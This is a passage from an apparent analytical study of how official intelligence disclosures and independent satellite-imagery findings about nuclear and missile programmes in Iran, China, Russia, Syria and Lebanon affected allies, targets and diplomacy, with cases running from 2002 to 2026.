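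Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, judges that the Iraq affair damaged the credibility of American intelligence agencies for decades. The damage is hard to measure, but a British parliamentary vote gives some idea of it. On 29 August 2013 the British government published its Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. That evening the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against the government's motion on military action. Prime Minister David Cameron told members during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Within weeks, UN inspectors confirmed that sarin, a nerve agent, had been used. Iraq had also left many members of Parliament opposed to another war whatever the evidence, so the vote does not show how much of the defeat was due to distrust of intelligence.

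### Fordow, 2009

On 25 September 2009, at a G20 summit in Pittsburgh, President Barack Obama, President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Gordon Brown of Britain announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran's larger enrichment plant, at Natanz, had been public knowledge since 2002. The new plant, Fordow, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to produce material for roughly one bomb a year.

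Western agencies had watched the site for several years without telling the public. On 21 September, before the three leaders spoke, Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second plant, probably because it had learned that others had found it. The leaders therefore had less secrecy to lose by speaking.

When the United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Fordow on 25 September 2009, they wanted Iran to open the site to inspectors. They also wanted Russia and China to back tougher sanctions if talks in Geneva on 1 October failed. President Obama had told President Dmitry Medvedev of Russia about the plant privately on 23 September, and Medvedev said publicly that day that sanctions were sometimes inevitable. Chinese officials, who also heard shortly before the announcement, were more guarded.

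Iran soon agreed in Geneva to admit inspectors, who visited Fordow in late October. It also agreed in principle to send most of its enriched uranium abroad in return for reactor fuel, but then backed away. It kept building, and when the IAEA's board censured it in November, it announced plans for ten more enrichment plants. Fordow began enriching uranium around the end of 2011 and stopped only under the 2015 nuclear deal, which followed years of oil and banking sanctions and direct negotiations with Washington.

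There is better evidence that the announcement influenced Russia and China. Both voted for the board's resolution of 27 November 2009, which told Iran to stop building Fordow and passed by 25 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. It was the board's first resolution against Iran in almost four years. Both also voted for new UN sanctions in June 2010, but that is weaker evidence because they had already voted for sanctions on Iran before the announcement.

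| Sanctions resolution | Fordow public? | Votes for, against, abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1737, December 2006 | No | 15, 0, 0 | For |
| 1747, March 2007 | No | 15, 0, 0 | For |
| 1803, March 2008 | No | 14, 0, 1 | For |
| 1929, June 2010 | Yes | 12, 2, 1 | For |

Russia and China had voted for sanctions on Iran three times before the news about Fordow could have influenced them. The resolution that followed the disclosure was the harshest of the four, but it also had the least support in the Council. Brazil and Turkey voted against it because they had just negotiated a fuel exchange with Iran.

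Russia and China had other reasons to vote for the sanctions of June 2010. On 17 September 2009, eight days before the announcement, Obama had cancelled a missile defence plan in Poland and the Czech Republic that Russia strongly opposed. He signed the New START arms treaty with Medvedev the following April, and lifted American sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter shortly before the Council met. China negotiated for months and got a text that largely spared its energy trade with Iran. Iran also strengthened the case for sanctions in February 2010 by starting to enrich uranium to nearly 20%, much closer to bomb grade. The disclosure probably influenced the November vote in Vienna, which was about Fordow itself and took place after inspectors had visited the site, but its effect on the June sanctions is much less certain.

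### Hezbollah's missile workshops, 2017 onwards

Israel's campaign against missile production by Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed movement in Lebanon, comes closer to a test of disclosure without force. Israel and Hezbollah deterred each other in Lebanon, where an Israeli air strike risked severe retaliation. According to Riemer and Sobelman, Israel therefore used only diplomacy there, with a strong emphasis on disclosure.

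The weapons were precision-guided missiles, which, unlike most of Hezbollah's rockets, could hit a particular power station or air base. In 2017 Herzi Halevi, the head of Israeli military intelligence, said in a public lecture that Iran had spent the past year trying to set up factories for precision weapons in Lebanon and Yemen. The press then reported on the sites, a possible Israeli strike and the cabinet's disagreements over it. The resulting war scare peaked in early September, during a large Israeli exercise near the border. Later that month Gadi Eizenkot, the chief of staff, said no precision capability in Lebanon threatened Israel's strategic assets.

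Riemer and Sobelman think his remark may mean that the project had stalled. But the project may only have been at an early stage, and the general had reason to reassure the public after a war scare. In early 2018, Israeli officials were again expressing alarm about the missiles.

In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a map of Beirut marked with three sites where, he said, Hezbollah was converting ordinary rockets into guided missiles. A senior Israeli intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah emptied the sites within days and had to find new ones. This is the clearest change in a target's behaviour in any of these campaigns, although the evidence comes from Israel, which claimed the success.

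The evacuation also weakened Israel's public case. Within a week of the speech, Lebanon's foreign minister took ambassadors to the places on Netanyahu's map to show them there were no missiles. If the Israeli official was right, the diplomats saw empty buildings because the disclosure had prompted the evacuation. When Netanyahu identified another site in Beirut in 2020, Hezbollah invited journalists to look at it the same evening.

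Israel had also hoped that foreign governments would force Iran and Hezbollah to abandon the project, but Riemer and Sobelman report limited success. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Lebanese government to hold Hezbollah to account, though Washington already shared Israel's view of Hezbollah. The project continued, and during the war of autumn 2024, seven years after Halevi's lecture, Israel was still bombing what it described as missile production sites in Lebanon.

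So "partial success" here means some disruption for an unknown length of time. Even that may owe more to fear of attack than to publicity, since Israel could bomb the sites on Netanyahu's map. The comparison with southern Syria helps little because Israel had also used force there. In March 2019 Israel published "The Golan File", with photographs of the leaders of a Hezbollah network near the border, maps of its sites and footage from observation posts. But Israel had been bombing in Syria since 2013, and the killing of Iranian and Hezbollah commanders in 2015 had already stalled an earlier version of the network.

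### Ukraine and the Russian anti-satellite weapon

Although the American and British warnings of 2021–22 concerned a plan for war rather than a weapons programme, they are the best-known case of disclosures changing allies' conduct but not the target's. Dylan and Maguire describe how William Burns, the CIA director, privately told Vladimir Putin in November 2021 that Washington was concerned and how much it knew. Putin may therefore have learned little from the public releases, which peaked between mid-January and mid-February 2022.

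European governments had more to learn from the releases, but Russia's own actions also changed their minds. Germany suspended approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline on 22 February, the day after Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine, and the heaviest sanctions followed the invasion. The warnings probably sped up the response, because governments had already discussed what they would do. The releases also helped restore some of the credibility that American intelligence had lost over Iraq.

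In 2024 the White House disclosed intelligence about a Russian weapon at a time it had not chosen. On 14 February Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, publicly urged President Joe Biden to declassify information about an unspecified "serious national security threat". Reporters soon learned that it concerned a Russian nuclear weapon for use against satellites. The next day the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it, and said that deployment would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Officials said they had intended to approach Moscow privately before saying anything in public.

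A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, whoever owned them, so countries friendly to Russia had their own reason to object. Within days, Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised the matter with the Chinese and Indian foreign ministers at a conference in Munich. Putin said on 20 February that Russia had always opposed placing nuclear weapons in space.

The United States and Japan then proposed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the treaty's ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit. Just before the vote on 24 April, a Russian and Chinese amendment to cover all kinds of space weapons failed, with seven votes for and seven against. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, complaining that it did not cover other space weapons. A separate Russian draft failed by the same vote in May.

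A government could support the American text without believing the American intelligence, because the text mostly repeated an obligation that nearly every member had already accepted. The thirteen votes in favour may therefore not mean that the disclosure succeeded. The Council split evenly on the wider question of which weapons to ban in space. China's abstention is also hard to interpret, because China has often abstained on drafts that Russia vetoed, and its own satellites would have been at risk.

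The vote put Russia in the awkward position of vetoing a rule it claimed to follow, but it did not bring inspections or a Russian promise that anyone could check. American officials linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia had launched in February 2022 into an unusual, high-radiation orbit. Commercial trackers reported in April 2025 that the satellite seemed to be spinning out of control, but a breakdown would not be evidence that diplomacy had restrained Moscow. A delay in deployment would also be little evidence of restraint, because American officials had not suggested in February 2024 that deployment was close.

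### The American accusation against China in 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear explosive tests. He dated one test to 22 June 2020 and said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2019 it had expressed only "concerns". Neither country has ratified the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and has never entered into force.

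The speech also had a wider purpose, as an accusation of Chinese testing could support either arms control talks or an American nuclear test. New START had expired the previous day, and in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, DiNanno (2026) hoped for a new era of arms control. His colleague Christopher Yeaw said at the Hudson Institute on 17 February that he hoped China would accept President Donald Trump's offer of strategic stability talks. Trump had also announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China.

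China's foreign ministry called US claims of secret Chinese nuclear tests "outright lies" in a statement quoted in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). It said Washington was inventing an excuse to restart its own tests. A spokesman then urged the United States to renew its commitment to the testing moratorium.

DiNanno said China had used decoupling, setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. A 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, put the greatest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock like that at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. A 300-ton explosion in rock might therefore look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, said on the day of the speech that its global network can reliably detect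 explosions of about 500 tonnes or more (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). The network can sometimes detect smaller ones at a known test site, where analysts can compare the signals with records of earlier explosions.

Yeaw later added a time, 9:18 GMT, and a magnitude, 2.75, which allowed outsiders to check the charge but not to settle it. Floyd (2026) reported two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart, and said their cause could not be determined with confidence from the data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR that he had found no signature of an explosive test.

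A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified information about the 2020 test. But Washington released mostly its conclusion and little of the evidence behind it. By mid-February no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), by the Polish research institute PISM. PISM (2026) still thought the US agencies were probably confident in their sources, since the assessments went back to the Biden administration and members of Congress with access to them had not objected. Its analysts saw little prospect of an objective answer without an on-site inspection, which the treaty allows only once it is in force.

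Daryl Kimball, the head of a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, warned that an American test in response would set off tests by other nuclear-armed states. In the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, he recommended technical talks instead. This is an unusual case of the pessimism mechanism, because the government most likely to copy the alleged violation was the one that had disclosed it. By early October the United States was not known to have conducted a nuclear test in response. The Energy Department announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026).

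Private talks had been going on in the meantime. In late September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration was quietly talking with Beijing about its growing arsenal, amid doubts about China's compliance with the test ban. In October, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* described informal talks about letting each side visit the other's nuclear laboratories. One source said the Chinese had raised the idea first and the Americans would also discuss visits to test sites. The administration was preparing a separate proposal for verifying that nobody was carrying out low-yield tests.

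If such visits take place, they would be a larger concession on openness than most accused states have made. But it is unclear whether the accusation prompted China to suggest them. CNN's source dated the suggestion only to 2026, so it may have come before DiNanno's speech. Some former American officials suspected that Beijing only wanted a good atmosphere before President Xi Jinping met Trump in September. China also had reason to discourage Trump from resuming tests, whether or not the charge was true.

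Xi gave Trump no encouragement on the larger American aim of three-way arms talks with Russia, pointing out that the American and Russian arsenals were much larger than China's. The United States has about 5,000 warheads and China about 600. 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), a Chinese news report on the CNN story, presented the visits as a way to build trust and stressed that China still considered the three-way format unfair and unworkable. It noted that China had taken diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing in March. Such a tour is a much smaller concession for China than a visit to Lop Nur would be.

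### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The disclosures that most affected diplomacy over Iran in 2025 began in April 2018, when Netanyahu publicly presented thousands of documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Israeli agents had stolen them from a building in Tehran that January. Netanyahu wanted the United States to leave the 2015 nuclear deal. Trump left it eight days after the presentation, but he had promised to do so for years. Britain, France and Germany saw the same documents and stayed in the deal, arguing that Iran's past deceit made inspections more necessary.

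That September Netanyahu also identified a warehouse in Tehran where he said Iran had kept nuclear equipment. Riemer and Sobelman think this may have added to the pressure on the IAEA to inspect it. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found traces of processed uranium that Iran never explained to their satisfaction. It took years for the Israeli accusation to become a finding by the IAEA, which other governments trusted more than Israel.

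The IAEA reported on 31 May 2025 that Iran had carried out secret nuclear work at several undeclared sites up to the early 2000s. On 12 June its board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and a sixth round of talks between American and Iranian negotiators, planned for 15 June, did not take place.

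The board's decision gave Israel diplomatic cover, but it probably didn't cause the attack, which Israel had spent a long time preparing. Israel also published claims that Iran was secretly close to a bomb. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that American intelligence agencies believed Iran was not building one. Trump said she was wrong, and on 22 June the United States joined the attack, bombing nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

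Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so governments knew less about its uranium after the war than before it. Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 deal to bring back UN sanctions that September. Russia and China, which had voted for most of those sanctions between 2006 and 2010, now called their return illegal. Since those votes, the evidence against Iran had grown, while both countries' relations with the West had become much worse. Their reversal suggests that politics influenced their 2010 votes more than the photographs of Fordow did.

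Diplomacy again gave way to force on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities. A six-week war followed until Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 8 April, according to Rudaw, which described a final settlement as still pending. Western officials have feared that Iran might move towards a nuclear test if it decided that enough of its programme had survived. Some social media users had already claimed that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret tests, which Floyd rejected. Independent monitoring is useful in such cases because it can refute false claims as well as support true ones.

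### Who moved, and who chose to publish

Allies responded more readily than targets in 2009 and 2022, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the disclosers usually asked less of them. Voting at the UN is easy compared with closing an enrichment plant. When a target could make a similarly easy concession, it often did so quickly. Iran admitted inspectors to Fordow within a month, Iraq accepted surveillance flights, and Hezbollah moved out of three buildings. France, though an ally, refused when Washington asked for something harder in 2003.

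Allies' reactions seem to have depended more on whether outsiders could check the claim. IAEA inspectors visited Fordow, and commercial satellites photographed the Russian army near Ukraine. In 2003 inspectors' findings contradicted the American case against Iraq, and in 2026 seismologists could not determine who was right about Lop Nur. Governments gave the disclosing state more support in the first two cases than in the last two. With so few cases this is only suggestive, and the accusation against China may still gain supporters.

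Governments chose to run all these campaigns, which makes their effects hard to judge. Nilsson points out that successful deterrence often leaves no visible result, so the known cases are more often failures. But governments also like to publicise their successes, and much of the evidence for Israel's comes from Israeli officers. These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The timing of a disclosure also makes its effect hard to judge. Riemer (2024), in *Official public intelligence disclosure as a tool of foreign policy*, thinks disclosure can help a state deter or compel before outright war. But governments also publish when they are preparing for war themselves, as Washington was in 2003, and the target's behaviour is then weak evidence of whether publicity could have worked in calmer conditions.

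The Russian anti-satellite case partly avoids this problem, because Turner forced the White House to speak before it was ready. The disclosure achieved no more than the planned campaigns did. A text won broad support, but Russia did not visibly change its conduct. One case can't show that official timing makes no difference, and the private approach officials had planned might also have failed.

Governments also influence other states by keeping quiet. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert, and said nothing publicly. Israeli leaders reckoned that President Bashar al-Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody forced him to admit the loss, and he did not retaliate. The United States published its evidence about the reactor in April 2008, more than seven months later. A list of disclosures would include the case only from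 that date, and so miss the period when Israel's silence may have helped to prevent a war.

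## Discoveries by non-government experts and what followed

Israel stayed officially silent about its raid on the Syrian reactor. About seven weeks after the raid, in late October 2007, the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of the building it thought Israel had bombed.

Besides finding secret sites and testing official claims, experts outside government estimate what governments refuse to disclose. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, calculated in 2010 that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. As they were about to publish, the Obama administration released the true number, 5,113, for the first time.

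Experts also tip off journalists, as one did before the 1995 story about India's test site. Governments can use experts to publicise information without being named as the source. Readers usually cannot tell when this is happening, and the expert may not know either. This matters when judging the effects of publicity, because a private discovery avoids the problem of official selection only if no government supplied the information.

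### From a training ground to three silo fields

The best-known independent discovery came in 2021, when analysts found that China was building some 300 new missile silos, the reinforced underground shafts from which missiles can be launched. China previously had about 20 silos for its intercontinental ballistic missiles.

The search began with a Chinese state television clip of a military exercise. Kristensen matched features in the clip to commercial satellite pictures and found a previously unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, where crews were building new kinds of silo. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* traces the construction of one silo through successive pictures. Workers cleared the ground in July 2019. By early August they had dug a hole six metres wide inside a shallower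 one 14 to 15 metres wide, and a month later a solid shelter covered both. The silo was finished by the time the shelter was removed.

The builders seemed to have switched to a tent or an inflated cover for a later group of 11 silos, begun in late 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. The covers kept out cold and sandstorms and hid the work from satellites. But they also made the sites easier for analysts to find, because an inflated dome of more than 4,000 square metres is far more visible in a desert than a six-metre hole.

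Decker Eveleth, a university student working with Jeffrey Lewis at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, looked for such shelters elsewhere. He used pictures from Planet, whose satellites photograph the same ground almost daily at a resolution of about three metres. He found a site near Yumen in Gansu province that covers about 700 square miles. Sharper images would have been little use for a first search because each covers only about 30 square miles.

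In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 construction sites there and gave several reasons for calling them silos. The shelters matched those at Jilantai, and images taken before some of the shelters went up showed circular pits. Each site was about three kilometres from its nearest neighbour, and trenches, presumably for cables, connected groups of ten sites to what may be launch control centres. Lewis and Eveleth first said that work began after February 2021, but corrected this when older images showed construction from March 2020. SpaceNews reported that Lewis also searched a year of European radar images to see when the ground had changed.

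Matt Korda, Kristensen's colleague, then searched the deserts of Xinjiang for the same domes and found a row of them near Hami, about 380 kilometres from Yumen (The New York Times, *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, 2021). Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute used European Space Agency images to find a third field near Ordos, in Inner Mongolia. His institute belongs to the US Air Force, so this was not strictly a non-government discovery, although he used the same method.

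| Field | Made public in 2021 | What images showed at the time | Early estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 30 June | 119 or 120 construction sites | 120 silos |
| Hami | 26 July | 14 domes, and ground cleared for 19 more | About 110 silos |
| Ordos | 12 August | At least 29 sites, 13 with domes | About 40 silos |

The Hami estimate was largely a forecast. Korda and Kristensen could see 33 sites and inferred the rest from the grid marked out on the ground. Their forecast seems to have been good. Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, counted 319 silos across the three fields, with most of the growth apparently at Ordos. That year Admiral Charles Richard, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, spoke of room for 360 missiles in remarks the command published. In later reports, the Pentagon said only that there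 were at least 300 silos.

### Silos or windmills

Chinese state media suggested that the Americans had found a wind farm. Analysts had to take this seriously because wind turbines, like missile silos, can stand in regular rows in empty places. The Federation of American Scientists looked at other Chinese sites with a similar pattern and found that the structures there were much smaller and closer together. There were signs of some turbines at Yumen too, but the United States also has missile silos close to wind turbines, so the presence of turbines does not rule out silos.

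The best evidence came when the builders removed the shelters, more than 40 of them by late 2021, including at least 29 at Yumen. This exposed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with small buildings beside them and access roads wide enough for missile trucks to turn. A satellite had also photographed what appeared to be crews loading a missile at one of the older silos at Jilantai. Even so, the analysts kept calling them "suspected" silos and warned against confirmation bias, since similar domes might exist at sites they had not yet spotted.

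No picture could show how many missiles China meant to put in the silos. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking China planned a "shell game", in which an enemy has to attack every silo because it does not know which ones are loaded. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters for this reason. Eveleth was neutral. Kristensen and Korda (2021) doubted the idea because one large field would have been enough for a shell game, and China was building three.

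James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, thought China was likely playing a shell game, with fewer missiles than silos, partly because it had too little plutonium and enriched uranium to arm a missile for every silo. He said that solid evidence of China producing more of this material would change his mind. In *China's Silos*, Cameron (2021) recommends that other analysts also state what evidence would change their minds, because people who accepted the same satellite pictures were drawing opposite conclusions about Chinese strategy.

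### What American officials already knew

After the Hami story appeared, Strategic Command posted a link to it with the comment "The public has discovered what we have been saying all along" (Wu and Gambrell, in *US military warns China is building more nuclear missile silos*). The comment had some basis, since the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had predicted in May 2019 that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, and the Pentagon had mentioned in its 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports on China that the country was considering silos for a new missile. But officials had offered the public little evidence, and some outside experts doubted the forecasts.

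General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command from 2016 to 2019, said in September 2021 that he had watched the Chinese build-up from there, but that "it was in very classified channels and you couldn't talk about it", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China’s Expedited ICBM Program Has Been a Top US Secret*. The earliest known work at Yumen dates from March 2020, after Hyten had left the command, so he must have seen something other than the silo fields, perhaps the wider modernisation or the first silos at Jilantai. Writers often misread his remark as meaning that Washington had long known about the fields.

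American satellites probably photographed the three fields before the private analysts found them. The New York Times said they had probably seen the work at Hami months earlier. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Isn’t the Government Telling Us About Chinese Nuclear Weapons?* treated this as certain and complained that the government had said nothing. Pentagon officials told The Washington Times (2021) that US intelligence agencies had identified the Ordos field in the previous few weeks. That article appeared on 12 August, the day Lee published his own finding.

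On the same day, Richard told a conference that he usually had to pay people to do this kind of work, and encouraged anyone who enjoyed looking at satellite pictures of China to carry on. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* remarks that the Pentagon seemed happy to let outsiders publish the evidence for its case. This helped the Pentagon because officials could discuss the silos by pointing to a commercial image, without revealing what American satellites can see. The published accounts do not suggest that anyone in government told Eveleth or Korda where to look, but their findings were almost as useful to the Pentagon as if it had deliberately released the information through them.

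### Beijing's denials and Washington's arguments

China kept building and did not explain what it was building. Asked about Hami on 30 July 2021, its foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation. When the Pentagon described all three fields in its 2023 report, the Chinese defence ministry accused it of sensationalising something that did not exist, but did not explicitly deny that the silos were there, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025).

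This is odd behaviour for a state that wants to deter attack, since a deterrent works better if the enemy believes in it. Some analysts thought China had meant the silos to be found, because they were so large and the Hami field was close to an internment camp that foreigners were already photographing from space. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests that Beijing may instead have planned to announce the silos once they were complete, but analysts found them first. In that case, the disclosure would have done little more than take away China's choice of when to announce them.

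Chinese nuclear experts heard very little about the discovery from their own media. Zhao (2021), in *What's Driving China's Nuclear Buildup?*, writes that the experts stayed almost silent, and that several Chinese security experts asked him privately whether the silos were really windmills. There was little sign of debate in China that summer, although Korda argues that outside research has opened up debate in closed countries such as China. The most outspoken Chinese commentator was Hu Xijin, editor of the state-owned *Global Times*, who accused American institutions of hyping the reports to put pressure on China and called for a stronger nuclear deterrent.

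People in Washington mostly took the silo discoveries as support for what they already believed, as Kristensen and Korda had predicted. Bugos and Masterson (2021) report in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* that Republicans in Congress wanted to modernise the American arsenal faster. The State Department urged Beijing to discuss ways of reducing the risk of an arms race. In the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, Korda and Kristensen warned that responding with more American weapons could lead China to build even more. They proposed offering to limit American missile defences in exchange for limits on Chinese forces.

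Senior officials had taken similar positions before the discovery. In February 2021 Secretary of State Antony Blinken promised to pursue arms control to reduce the dangers from China's growing arsenal. In April Richard called China's expansion "breathtaking", and in August he said the word might not be enough. In March 2022 he told the Senate that the three new fields showed how much China valued land-based missiles, and asked Congress to keep paying for a replacement for America's own (Richard (2022), in *Statement of Charles A. Richard*), a programme the Air Force had begun years earlier.

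In September 2021, after the discovery, Richard formally declared to the Secretary of Defense that China's expansion was a "strategic breakout", meaning it was so fast that the Pentagon had to change its plans. But he had classified intelligence and would presumably have reached the same conclusion without the newspaper reports. The pictures may have had more influence on people without such access, and The War Zone thought the pictures had won over some former critics of the Pentagon's forecasts.

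China probably finished building the silos in 2022. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields, filling about a third of the silos. This is consistent with either a shell game or a plan to fill the rest later. The Pentagon identified the missiles as belonging to the DF-31 family, whereas Lewis and Eveleth had expected the newer DF-41. American assessments that became public in 2024 mentioned silo lids that might not be fully operational and missiles that might contain water instead of fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Did the DOD Know About Chinese Missiles* treats these faults as serious if true.

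The diplomatic results were more limited. Hyten had said in September 2021 that the United States and China needed to start talking about nuclear weapons (Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2021)). They held one round of official arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The contacts reported in 2026 concern nuclear tests and visits to laboratories, and by early October no agreement limited the silos. The analysts are not to blame for this, because Beijing had already rejected three-way talks with Washington and Moscow in 2020. Nicola Leveringhaus, in RUSI's *De-constructing Talk on Missile Silo Construction in China*, observes that by building the silos China repeated a refusal it had already made clear.

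### Natanz, 2002–03

Iran made far larger concessions after an exile group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz. On 14 August 2002, at a press conference in Washington, the National Council of Resistance of Iran named two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The council was the political wing of the People's Mujahedin, an opposition movement that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. Governments had good reason to doubt the council's claims, and it was partly wrong about Natanz, which it described as a plant for making reactor fuel.

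David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security obtained commercial satellite images of a site in Iran. Pictures from September 2002 showed huge underground halls under construction, and the two analysts concluded that Iran was building a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium. CNN broadcast the images on 12 December.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had already asked Iranian officials in September whether the press reports were true. They agreed to a visit in October, then postponed it until February 2003. At Natanz he saw about 160 assembled centrifuges in a pilot plant, as well as underground halls intended for some 50,000 more.

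Building the plant was not clearly a violation, because Iran's agreement with the IAEA did not then require it to declare a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Violations came to light once inspectors began asking questions. Iran had not reported uranium it imported from China in 1991, and it had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. In September 2003 the IAEA's board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to account for its nuclear work. On 21 October, during a visit by the British, French and German foreign ministers, Iran agreed to the suspension and promised to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

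In their National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had also halted a secret weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work. Few official documents attribute a government's retreat to disclosure so directly. But this pressure included inspections and the threat of sanctions as well as publicity, and the United States had invaded neighbouring Iraq earlier in 2003.

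The suspension lasted just over two years. Iran and the three European governments argued from the start about what it covered. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and it restarted enrichment early in 2006.

The source of the exiles' information is still disputed. They credited supporters inside Iran. Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of the last Shah, told The New Yorker in 2006 that a friendly government had given the information to more than one opposition group to avoid being the public source. Many suspect that the source was Israel. Others have reported that American intelligence already knew about Natanz and had told the IAEA before the press conference.

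If Ahy was right, a government chose when to reveal Natanz, and the disclosure belongs with the official campaigns, although it was presented as a private discovery. It would then be weaker evidence of what happens when outsiders publish on their own initiative. The government's role would matter less for the diplomacy that followed, because by February 2003 ElBaradei had seen the centrifuges and nobody had to trust the exiles or whoever had briefed them.

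The evidence about the Chinese silos was at least as good as the first evidence about Natanz, so the quality of the evidence can hardly explain the different results. As a non-nuclear member of the NPT, Iran had to admit inspectors. It also feared sanctions and perhaps invasion, and its suspension of enrichment was easy to reverse. The treaty sets no limit on China's arsenal, and Kristensen and Korda could only argue that the build-up went against the spirit of China's promise to negotiate on disarmament.

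### An estimate of 3,000 warheads

Private experts can also be badly wrong. In November 2011 The Washington Post reported on a three-year study of China's military tunnels by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, and his students. They had translated Chinese documents, watched Chinese television and examined satellite images, and described a tunnel network of about 3,000 miles. Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Other estimates at the time ranged from about 80 to 400.

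The tunnels existed, and Chinese media had reported on them, but they did not establish how many warheads China had. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, traced the Chinese-language sources for the figure of 3,000 warheads to an internet posting from the 1990s. Other critics doubted that China had enough plutonium. At about four kilograms each, 3,000 warheads would need some 12 tonnes, while outside estimates put China's military stock at roughly two.

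These objections appeared within weeks, but the official correction did not come until August 2012, when General Robert Kehler, then the head of Strategic Command, said he did not believe that China had hundreds or thousands more warheads than American intelligence had estimated. By then the claim had reached Congress, and a defence law signed in January 2013 required a report on the tunnels. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at about 500 warheads, still far below Karber's number after another decade of growth. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Karber saw support for his work in the Pentagon's description of thousands of underground facilities.

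Other experts could catch the mistake because Karber's sources were open to them too, whereas nobody outside government could have checked a classified estimate in the same way. But critics who had seen one inflated figure disproved may have become too ready to dismiss the next warning. *Why the Experts Missed China's Nuclear Expansion* (Eveleth and Panda, 2026) examines why most specialists did not foresee the silo fields. Lewis had expected to find some silos, but told Cipriani that there were many more than he or Eveleth had thought.

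### Funders, pictures and timing

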